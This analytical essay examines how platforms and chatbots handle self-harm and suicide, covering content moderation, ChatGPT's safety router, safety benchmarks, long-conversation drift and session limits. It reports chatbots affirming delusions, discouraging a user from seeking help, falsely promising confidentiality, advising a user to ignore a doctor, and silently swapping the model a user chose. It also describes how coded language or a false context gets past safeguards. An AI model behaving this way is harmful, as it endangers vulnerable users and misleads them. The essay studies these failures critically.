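Molly Russell, a 14-year-old London schoolgirl, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017 while suffering from depression. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up by her family, reports that the inquest heard she had seen 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram in her last six months, which is 11 or 12 a day.

The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that online material had contributed to Molly Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". In his October 2022 *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he described how the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had never requested. Some of the material discouraged talking to people who might have helped, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine.

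Walker, the coroner, raised six concerns, none of them about disguised language: children and adults shared the same platforms, nobody checked ages at sign-up, content was not suited to the user's age, algorithms chose what to show, parents could not see the material, and parents could not link a child's account to their own. Banning a search term does not block posts that appear without a search.

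By the time of the inquest, the platforms were filtering more than hashtags. In 2019 Meta and others began blurring or removing more images of self-harm and added warnings and links to help. In 2020 Instagram announced it would use technology to remove obvious examples of self-harm, according to the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar (2024).

*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 5,294 people, 95% of whom had harmed themselves. Only about 35% said the 2019 changes had affected what they saw, and only 10% said they had affected what they posted. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the restrictions made social media safer. More than 90% said they would be likely to click on a post that a platform had censored.

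The restrictions also hurt some of the people they were meant to protect. Roughly nine in ten of the about 1,000 respondents who answered a question about losing a post because of visible scars called the experience harmful or extremely harmful. Interviewees described platforms censoring pictures of long-healed scars. Most respondents were women or girls under 25 who had volunteered for the survey, so the percentages don't describe social media users in general. Still, the responses show a risk of over-refusal, because removing pictures of healed scars may hide someone's recovery.

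### Tests of Instagram and TikTok since 2024

In 2024 one of Meta's policy chiefs said the company was much better at removing harmful content than it had been three to five years earlier. Digitalt Ansvar tested Instagram the same year and called its moderation of self-harm content extremely deficient.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish their moderation decisions. The Molly Rose Foundation analyzed more than 12 million decisions about suicide and self-harm content that six platforms took between September 2023 and April 2024. The Star's *Social media firms failing to remove suicide content, research shows* (2024) reports that only one in 50 of the posts Instagram detected was a video, although people spent half their time in the app on Reels, its short videos. This suggests that Instagram was catching far less in video than in other formats, but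 it doesn't show what share Instagram missed, because viewing time is not the same as the number of posts.

Platforms also kept recommending harmful posts. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) examined recommendations to accounts that were registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK and had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, researchers watched 300 recommended Reels on Instagram and 342 recommended videos on TikTok, and judged 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos likely to be harmful, especially in large amounts. When they gave positive feedback on such videos, the apps notified them that they would see more like them for the next 30 days.

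Those percentages depend on a broad definition of harm, which included videos that expressed intense misery without mentioning suicide. The foundation also says its accounts did not imitate a typical teenager. But the broad definition does not explain the foundation's finding that the most extreme material, which promoted suicide and self-harm or referred to methods, was three to eight times as likely to appear in TikTok's recommendations as among the most popular posts under relevant hashtags.

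Amnesty International (2025) set up test accounts in France that posed as teenagers interested in mental health. Within three to four hours, TikTok showed them videos that romanticized suicide. *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children from suicide, self harm* (People vs Big Tech, 2026) describes a campaign group's June 2026 test of new accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The accounts received posts that glorified suicide, self-harm and anorexia even with TikTok's Restricted Mode on. The test used only four accounts, but it shows that a user does not have to train the algorithm first to receive such posts.

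NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes a wider audit of 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, which found 51 of them broken, buried in settings or missing. In one case the auditors describe for the Social Science Research Council, TikTok responded to a search for eating-disorder content from a teenager's account by suggesting a search about concealing the disorder. Meta disputes some of this work, saying in BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* that critics of its accounts for teenagers misrepresent how the settings work.

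In the UK, rules requiring platforms to protect children from self-harm and pro-eating-disorder content took effect in summer 2025. Just before then, over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds in a large survey said they had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. When the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) repeated the survey the following April and May, the share was still over a third.

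Several of these tests come from groups that campaign for stricter regulation. The tests count only what got through, not what the platforms removed, so they can't be used to calculate a filter's sensitivity. They also don't measure how much of the surviving content used coded language. Some of it was barely disguised, since the Molly Rose Foundation found hundreds of posts by looking under hashtags commonly used for the subject.

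### Indirect language and private symbols

A chatbot filter based on a fixed word list would become outdated, as Instagram's did. A classifier can recognize phrases that nobody put on a list, but it learns from examples collected at a particular time. Nelson and colleagues based the coded terms in their test of Verily's filter on published research and online communities, so the test covers expressions that researchers already knew. Nelson and colleagues call for datasets that developers keep updating as slang changes.

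Updating a filter's list of slang will not help it detect distress that someone expresses in ordinary words, like the student's remark that nobody would notice if she were gone. Nelson and colleagues cite research showing that people often communicate distress indirectly and that even clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance.

Stamatis and colleagues found a more unusual example in their audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. One user told Ash about a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for topics such as self-harm and suicidal thoughts, while colors showed how close the user was to acting. Later the user referred to these topics only in code. Ash's safety classifier did not flag these messages because they contained no explicit reference to self-harm or suicide. The conversational model recognized the code and gave the user crisis resources.

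Ash's classifier runs separately from the model that writes the replies. Its first stage turns a message into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to flag possible signs of risk. A language model then checks the flagged messages. The first stage probably didn't flag the symbols, so they never reached the language model, which might have recognized them. The classifier alone controls Ash's crisis banner, so the user would have seen no banner for these messages.

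The conversational model had an advantage over the classifier because the user had explained the system of symbols to it. If the explanation had been in a diary, or in an old chat that the model could no longer access, the model would have understood the symbols no better than the classifier did. The model had also been trained on psychotherapy records, so a general-purpose chatbot might not have done as well.

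This is a single episode, and four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The audit also relied mainly on another language model to find conversations for clinicians to review, so the clinicians would probably have missed a code that neither model could detect.

### How chatbots differ from social media

On Instagram, users write the harmful posts and can choose spellings that the filter doesn't detect. A chatbot writes its own replies, so an output filter can still catch a dangerous answer to a coded question, unless the chatbot replies in the same code. The developer can also retrain the chatbot, an option Instagram never had with its users.

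Codes also spread differently on social media than in chatbot conversations. An altered hashtag was useful because other people could search for it, copy it and like posts that used it. A private chatbot conversation has no such audience, so users have less reason to adopt a shared term. A system like the Ash user's may therefore appear in only one person's conversations and never reach any list or training set. People can still bring slang from elsewhere and trade advice online about getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

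The ability to read context helped Ash's model interpret the symbols, but it also lets users evade safeguards by writing in plain English and giving a false context. Stamatis and colleagues gave chatbot models prompts about eating disorders, then followed up with one sentence claiming a harmless purpose. The share of harmful replies rose from 58% to 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but barely changed for GPT-5.2, going from 54% to 52%. A language model scored the replies, and the researchers tested the models without the filters used in products.

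People often use coded language for reasons other than evading a filter. Gerrard points to a punk scene in New Brunswick whose members used shared signals on social media to organize underground concerts. Stewart and colleagues treat unusual spelling partly as a sign of belonging, and some Twitter users altered eating-disorder tags that Twitter had not banned. The Ash user explained the symbols openly. A person may simply want to mention self-harm without writing the word.

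A user's reason for writing in code matters when a developer decides how a chatbot should respond. If the chatbot blocks the message, someone who was only being discreet may switch to a more obscure code. Chancellor suggested that Instagram leave the tags searchable, put links to help organizations on the results page and offer recovery-related terms in the search box. A chatbot can also ask the user what a symbol means.

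## Routing sensitive conversations to a reasoning model

When a classifier flags a message, a product can pass it to a different model instead of blocking it, so the user still gets a reply written for the conversation. OpenAI began testing a safety router that does this in ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company.

### The router OpenAI announced

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon use this router to send conversations in which its system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected.

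OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI said that in its tests these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick. The announcement gave no results for conversations with people in distress. A model that resists users who are trying to get around the rules could still fail to notice that a polite user is in danger.

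Users had noticed the router by late September. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted an explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for the purpose, when a conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider trigger than the announcement had given. The router judged each message separately, so the next could return to the model the user had selected. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

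### Objections from users

Turley was responding to complaints about GPT-4o, an older model whose users often found GPT-5 cold. Many had not agreed to the switch and did not want it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who wrote that adults deserve to choose their own model but were getting "silent overrides" instead.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Users could ask, but they would first have to suspect a switch. At least one user, however, did see a label. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, the user describes choosing GPT-4o but repeatedly getting replies labeled "GPT-5 used". The user says this often happened in emotional or artistic conversations, where it changed the tone and intensity of the writing.

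In the most detailed complaint, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user who signs as Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges along with technical data showing which model had answered. Some replies came from gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented.

None of the triggering messages that Lex discusses sounds like distress. In one, the user expressed pleasure and called the chatbot by a nickname, Nexus. In another, the user asked how Nexus's opinion differed from the language model's. The selected model answered when the user asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply, but the safety model answered when the user said "That's amazing, Nexus" before making the same request.

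Lex concluded that the router was policing affection for the chatbot instead of detecting risk. One pair of messages is weak evidence for that, because they differed in both the praise and the nickname, and the earlier conversation may have differed too. The router may also have been working as OpenAI intended, since the company counts heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT among the problems it monitors. But OpenAI had publicly described the routing as a response to acute distress, and the router acted on much less in these messages.

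That mismatch is also why some users felt that OpenAI was treating them as fragile. Lex argued that a company that describes its router as a tool for acute distress implicitly labels everyone it reroutes as a potential crisis case. Others found the switching patronizing, and The Decoder reported complaints that it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. Lex asked OpenAI to publish what triggers the switch, and suggested that supplying a different model from the one a customer selected might be deceptive under Australian consumer law.

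OpenAI responded with a statement in which Turley presented the switch as extra care, compared it with sending hard questions to a reasoning model, and stressed that it was temporary. The statement did not offer a way to turn the router off. It also did not define a sensitive topic, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

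There is a case against an opt-out, although Turley did not make it. People strongly attached to GPT-4o would probably have been among the first to use one, and The Decoder describes such people as especially vulnerable to a chatbot that affirms destructive feelings. The lack of notice is harder to justify. With a small label on each rerouted reply, users would have known that a different model had answered, though people in distress would also have learned that a system had flagged them.

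Users' reaction to the switch also matters for setting the detector's threshold. People who had built a routine around one model's voice found a change of model much more intrusive than a hotline banner, so a low threshold is harder to justify than it first appears.

### Where ChatGPT sends these messages now

On 3 October 2025, about a month after announcing that reasoning models would take over sensitive conversations, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, that was better at recognizing distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on messages showing distress, so the router would send them to Instant instead, which replies sooner. The change applied to people who used the automatic setting or had selected a model that does not reason, such as GPT-4o.

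OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the center of the complaints, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It also reduced automatic switching to a reasoning model for hard questions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan lost this switching in December 2025. Other subscribers could turn it on or off, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which mentions no such control for safety routing.

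On 14 September 2026 OpenAI ended this switching for its Plus and Pro plans too, but kept the safety router. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", without naming the trigger or the model that takes over. In October ChatGPT moved to GPT-6, with a range of reasoning levels that starts at Instant. Subscribers can choose the level, but OpenAI has not explained what happens when a user says they want to die.

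OpenAI tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). It also runs its tests of disallowed content without routers or other system safeguards, to check the model's own behavior. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would look into the difference.

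### How much a router can help

A router is an external guardrail, but it works by switching to a model with a different disposition, and only when its detector flags a message. If the detector misses a student's message that nobody would notice if she were gone, the default model answers her as it would have without a router.

A short formula shows how much depends on those misses. Let r be the share of risky messages that the detector catches, s the rate at which the safer model gives a harmful reply to a risky message, and d the same rate for the default model. The share of all risky messages that get a harmful reply is then:

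H = r × s + (1 − r) × d

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector catches 80% of risky messages, the safer model fails on 1% and the default model fails on 10%. Out of 1,000 risky messages, the safer model answers 800 and fails on 8, while the default model answers the other 200 and fails on 20. The overall failure rate, H, is 2.8%, compared with 10% without a router. Of the 28 failures, 20 come from messages that the detector missed.

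The table shows how far H would fall if the developer improved one part of the system and left the others alone.

| Improvement | H |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| The safer model never fails (s = 0%) | 2.0% |
| The detector catches 90% (r = 90%) | 1.9% |
| The default model fails on 3% (d = 3%) | 1.4% |

With these numbers, improving the default model helps more than making the safer model perfect. To reach the same 1.4% by improving only the detector, the developer would have to raise r to about 96%.

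Cutting d from 10% to 3% is a 70% reduction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 retraining achieved reductions of about that size, cutting unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The default model's score on the company's mental health test rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

The router helps less as the default model improves. Its benefit is r × (d − s), which is 7.2 percentage points when d is 10% and 1.6 when d is 3%. If both models are equally safe, routing has no benefit, and if the second model is less safe, routing does harm. Once OpenAI made GPT-5 Instant the destination, routing could do little for people who were already using Instant, but it still mattered for those who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o.

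The formula probably underestimates H for routers, because it assumes the default model does equally well on the messages the detector catches and those it misses. The missed messages are likely to be indirect, and chatbots also tend to handle indirect messages badly. If the default model fails on 20% of the messages the detector misses, H rises from 2.8% to 4.8%.

Routing message by message also gives the detector many chances to miss. If someone sends ten risky messages and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each, there is an 89% chance that the default model will answer at least one. A better default model helps with the messages the detector misses. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request.

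H also doesn't count the harmless messages that a router diverts. A developer who judged a router by H alone would make the trigger as broad as possible, and people like Lex would then complain.

### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

OpenAI chose reasoning models in September 2025 on the premise that they would handle distress better. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that premise by comparing 125 configurations of 33 models from 14 providers. Each configuration was a model with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting.

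Each configuration went through the same 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with GPT-4o playing the patient. In 160, the patient faced one or more of four risks: suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The other 40 involved none of these risks. Danger could emerge slowly or get worse during the conversation, which a test of single messages can't reproduce. The researchers keep the patients' instructions and the transcripts private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

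To see whether the simulated patients sounded real, the researchers compared their language with 50 conversations between real people and a voice chatbot, Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated patients reveal suicidal thoughts the way real people do.

GPT-4o also judged the transcripts, using a detailed scoring guide. To check its judgments, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three independent ratings for each. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians agreed 89.4% of the time. A consensus smooths out individual slips and is easier to match than one clinician's ratings, so the higher figure does not show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician. Agreement was lowest on the severity of suicide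 risk, at 77.5% for GPT-4o with the consensus and 65.7% for pairs of clinicians.

The most important score here is the combined-risk score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers clinical judgement and risk exploration. Risk exploration means asking how immediate the danger is, what is contributing to it and what might protect the person. The configurations averaged 99.8 on clinical judgement but 79.9 on risk exploration, where the worst scored 22.1. Differences in the combined score therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly a model asks questions rather than how often it writes something harmful.

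Combined-risk scores ranged from 52.39 to 96.11, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Several cheap models scored nearly as well as much more expensive ones. The average overall score, which also covers qualities such as empathy and respect for boundaries, was almost the same for patients in imminent danger (96.38) as for those at low risk (96.81).

Vowels and colleagues compared a high reasoning setting with little or no reasoning in 30 matched pairs from 15 models, keeping the model and prompt the same within each pair. More reasoning improved the combined-risk score in 9 pairs and lowered it in 21, with a mean change of −0.58 points. Pairs from the same model are not independent, so the researchers also analyzed the two prompts separately. The mean changes were −0.61 and −0.55, and both margins of error included zero. Extra reasoning did not help on average, and the evidence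 that it hurt is weak.

The average hides differences between models. More reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by 4.59 points in one pair and lowered the score of xAI's Grok 4.3 by 4.60. Adding therapeutic instructions to the system prompt also had mixed effects. The score rose in 24 of 61 pairs and fell in 37, for a mean gain of 0.11 points. IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro gained 17.91 points from the instructions, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super lost 6.09 in one setting. A developer can't assume that a setting or prompt that helped one model will help another.

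These comparisons do not test routing. A higher reasoning setting makes the same model write more intermediate text before it answers, whereas a router can send the message to a model with different training. GPT-5 Thinking may have been safer than GPT-4o because of how OpenAI trained it, even if its reasoning contributed nothing. The other K-Bench results fit that explanation, since the best and worst configurations were 43.72 points apart. Comparing that gap between extremes with the average effect of more reasoning exaggerates the difference, but the choice of model probably matters much more than how long it reasons.

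A direct test would run the same risky conversations through ChatGPT with the router on and then off, and count the harmful replies. Vowels and colleagues could not do this because they used the models through developer interfaces, which may lack a consumer product's memory, filters and routing. Their conversations were also in English and sometimes reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning. None of the four risks they tested was psychosis or mania, so K-Bench does not show whether extra reasoning would help a model notice that a user's theory about prime numbers makes no sense.

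## Long conversations, break reminders and session limits

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer its training should have prevented. Whether keeping conversations short would help depends on why the long ones go wrong.

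### Why safety weakens

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the decline in three models whose weights anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a clinician or for information about weapons. The classifier Llama Guard labeled every reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe replies at three points in the conversation.

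| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, most of the decline came within the first six replies, which a user can get through in a few minutes. No practical session limit would end a conversation that early. But people in crisis are rarely trying to wear down a chatbot's refusals, so the rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots respond badly to ordinary distress.

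One possible cause is that the system prompt may lose influence as it becomes a smaller part of the text the model works from. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested this indirectly by having models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Repeating the full instructions partway through reduced the models' drift out of character by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Since repetition helped, distance from the original instructions was probably part of the problem. But playing a student is very different from answering a suicidal user, and safety training is stored in the model's weights rather than in the prompt, so this explanation fits system prompts better than the degradation OpenAI described.

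Replies may also worsen over a long conversation because a model tends to stay consistent with its own past replies, which serve as examples of how to continue. In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, the simulated user's messages generally grew milder while the model's replies kept getting worse. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have improved. They caution, however, that a mild-looking follow-up question can still pursue the original request.

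*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier ChatGPT model that went along with him. The researchers then gave this conversation to five other models as if it were their own and asked each to answer new messages from Lee. Anthropic also uses this method in its safety tests. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with the first 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave riskier replies as the history grew.

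Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, challenged Lee's beliefs more, showed more concern and more often pointed him to other people when they had more history. They sometimes admitted that earlier replies had been mistaken, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. The test used one invented conversation and, with few exceptions, one reply per message, but it shows that a long, bad history does not have to make a model worse.

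A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies doesn't fully explain why its replies get worse in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chats from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A separate analysis held constant how often the chatbot had already shown the same kind of behavior. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional replies and 4 points fewer that discouraged harm. Another language model judged the replies, and in earlier work its labels had matched those of human annotators only 77.9% of the time.

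A third possible explanation is that people disclose gradually, so the chatbot answers many messages before the danger is clear. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) simulated conversations based on documented cases and found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when the simulated user still expressed distress indirectly. That share alone doesn't show that replies in those stages were more likely to be harmful, because it also depends on how many replies came from them.

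*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, representing one a day from a stressed, isolated man who slides from odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 first described his state in clinical terms on day 5. GPT-4o did so on day 22, after three simulated weeks of answering him as if nothing were wrong. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

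Failures in long conversations may also come from user pressure rather than length itself, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to object. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The characters at first discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Two later supported the tester in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision, and one of those advised ignoring the doctor.

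All four explanations have some support, and they call for different remedies. Shortening the conversation should help if early instructions are losing their effect, the model is copying its earlier bad replies, or the user's repeated objections are changing its answers. It does harm if the removed text contains the user's disclosures.

### Reminders

ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up in August 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, OpenAI's sample read "Just checking in", followed by a question about whether this was a good time for a break. The user had to select "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared, but did not announce how often they would appear.

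Before ChatGPT had break reminders, OpenAI and MIT ran a monthlong study of 981 people who used it daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and according to the New York Times investigation, the company didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The skeptics had a point about the evidence, since lonely or distressed people may simply use a chatbot more. But a pop-up is easy to add, and waiting for a better study also carried risks for users.

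A user who clicks through a break reminder gets the same reply she would have received without it, so the reminder works only if it changes what she does. There is little evidence on whether it does. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that showed paid volunteers warnings about risks in their ChatGPT and Claude conversations for about a week, but its measures did not establish any change in behavior. OpenAI's own figures are unlikely to isolate the effect of the reminders, because by October 2025 the company had introduced them along with wider access to hotlines, rerouting and a retrained default model.

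Break reminders are probably also least effective for the users who most need them. Someone who has been awake for two nights and believes he is invincible will probably ignore a pop-up suggesting rest. The pop-up appears because the session is long, so he sees the same message as a programmer fixing a bug.

Some laws now require another kind of reminder, a notice that the chatbot is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague, who argue that such notices could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. They also doubt that the notices will do much for users who knowingly sought out a chatbot to talk to, but accept that reminders may help in some settings if companies word and time them carefully. Because the paper presents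 an argument and no trial results, the harm is a plausible risk rather than a measured effect.

The notice also fails some of the users it seems meant to help. After the full conversation about the simulation, GPT-4o told Lee that it was "an emergent mind". A notice that the chatbot is not human does not contradict that claim, because Lee already thinks it is a conscious machine.

### Time caps and closed chats

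A daily time cap forces the user to stop, while a break reminder only suggests it. Adam Raine was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and a two-hour cap would have cut that by about half. But a cap doesn't clear the conversation, so the user can return to the same chat the next morning with the earlier replies still there. Neither a daily cap nor a break reminder would have interrupted Sterna and colleagues' imaginary user, who wrote once a day for 30 days.

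Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November and limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. One lawsuit against the company concerned an adolescent who died by suicide after reportedly forming a months-long attachment to one of its chatbots. Excluding minors prevents drift in the conversations they would otherwise have had on the service. However, it relies on the company knowing who is a minor, and it does nothing for adults. A teenager who suddenly loses a confidant may also look for another one elsewhere. Hengesbach and Winters judged Character.AI's protections "too little, too late".

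A model can also end a conversation itself. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer app, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that abusive conversations could harm. Claude may end a conversation only when repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs Claude not to do so when users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others".

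The exception is sensible, but it covers only imminent harm and works only if Claude detects the risk. In Sterna and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the 30th and last message, when the imaginary user was most ill. The script portrayed psychosis, which may not have counted as imminent harm.

The closure would have had limited consequences for a real user, since Anthropic lets people start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. But this also lets someone determined to go on do so in a chat that no longer shows why the last one ended.

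### What a hard stop erases

Suppose the student who wrote that nobody would notice if she were gone then tells the chatbot about a bad week and a fight with her mother. The session reaches a limit and closes, so she opens a new chat and asks a factual question that sounds like homework. With the earlier messages, a good model might have recognized why she was asking, but unless some kind of memory carries them over, it has only the question. She may also have taken the closure as another rejection.

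The results for Lee suggest that the effect of starting over depends on the model. In the no-history condition, a model saw only his latest message, much as it would in a new chat. GPT-4o was far less risky in that condition, so a new chat would have helped its users, although even then GPT-4o did little to protect Lee. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant took the most protective steps when they had the whole history, and a new chat would have removed the context that prompted those steps. A session limit therefore helps most when the model's disposition is poor. As the model improves, the limit removes more evidence that the model could have used.

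A model can also recommend a break without ending the conversation and, unlike a timer, can base the advice on what the user has said. Sterna and colleagues counted how often each model advised the imaginary user to step away from the chatbot. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually recognized that he was ill but never gave this advice, and kept offering their own help. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it on day 3, when his experiences might still have been harmless, and repeated it on most days with little warmth. Sterna and colleagues criticize the GPT-5.1 models for keeping an ill man talking to the chatbot, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for sending him away before helping him test his beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the advice on 23 of the 30 days while remaining supportive, although the raters agreed poorly on how supportive replies were.

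### Safety summaries

OpenAI keeps notes on earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to use later, rather than imposing a hard stop. It announced these notes, called safety summaries, in May 2026, and ChatGPT consults them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long to keep considering it. OpenAI says the notes are not a general memory and do not personalize the chatbot.

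For the student, a note from the first chat could change how the model interprets her homework question in the second, without bringing back the full transcript and the old replies that might make the model drift. Leins and colleagues tested something similar in form, in which a second model read the recent conversation and wrote a few sentences telling the first what to correct. This cut drift by 87%, much more than repeating the original instructions did. The students in the test were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about suicidal users, but it gives some reason to think that a short, specific and recent note can influence a model more than a lot of older text.

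In OpenAI's tests of the May update, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. In cases of harm to others, they improved by 16% in single conversations and by 52% across separate ones. The results across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI does not name the model behind the single-conversation figures or say how many test conversations it used.

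More seriously, it gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, ChatGPT can have given the intended safe response before the update in at most two-thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests, and in at most 72% of those that ran across conversations. It was therefore still failing at least a third of the long tests nine months after OpenAI acknowledged the problem. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so ChatGPT's failure rate in everyday use was probably lower.

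The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI does not say who or what did the scoring. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note persists after the conversation ends. If the summarizing model mistakes a novelist's death scene for a statement about herself, the chatbot may later treat her as suicidal when she asks about cold medicines. OpenAI found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, but an average over ordinary users would hide a problem confined to a few people with inaccurate notes.

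Notes on who has talked about suicide are also among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbot companies' systems generally lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, and mechanisms for consent to the use of such data. Users may not realize this. All five Character.AI therapist chatbots that Hengesbach and Winters tested said that conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allowed it to share user data with third parties. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether people can read, correct or delete the notes about them. Someone who learns that a remark about dying can affect her other chats may decide not to make it, leaving no sign of risk for the model to respond to or the notes to record.

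OpenAI keeps the notes only "for a limited time" and doesn't say how long. Deleting them soon protects privacy but discards warnings. Raine's messages allegedly triggered self-harm flags from December 2024 until his death the following April. A note from December kept for only a few weeks would have expired long before he died, though newer notes might have replaced it.

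## Hotline messages and referral to people

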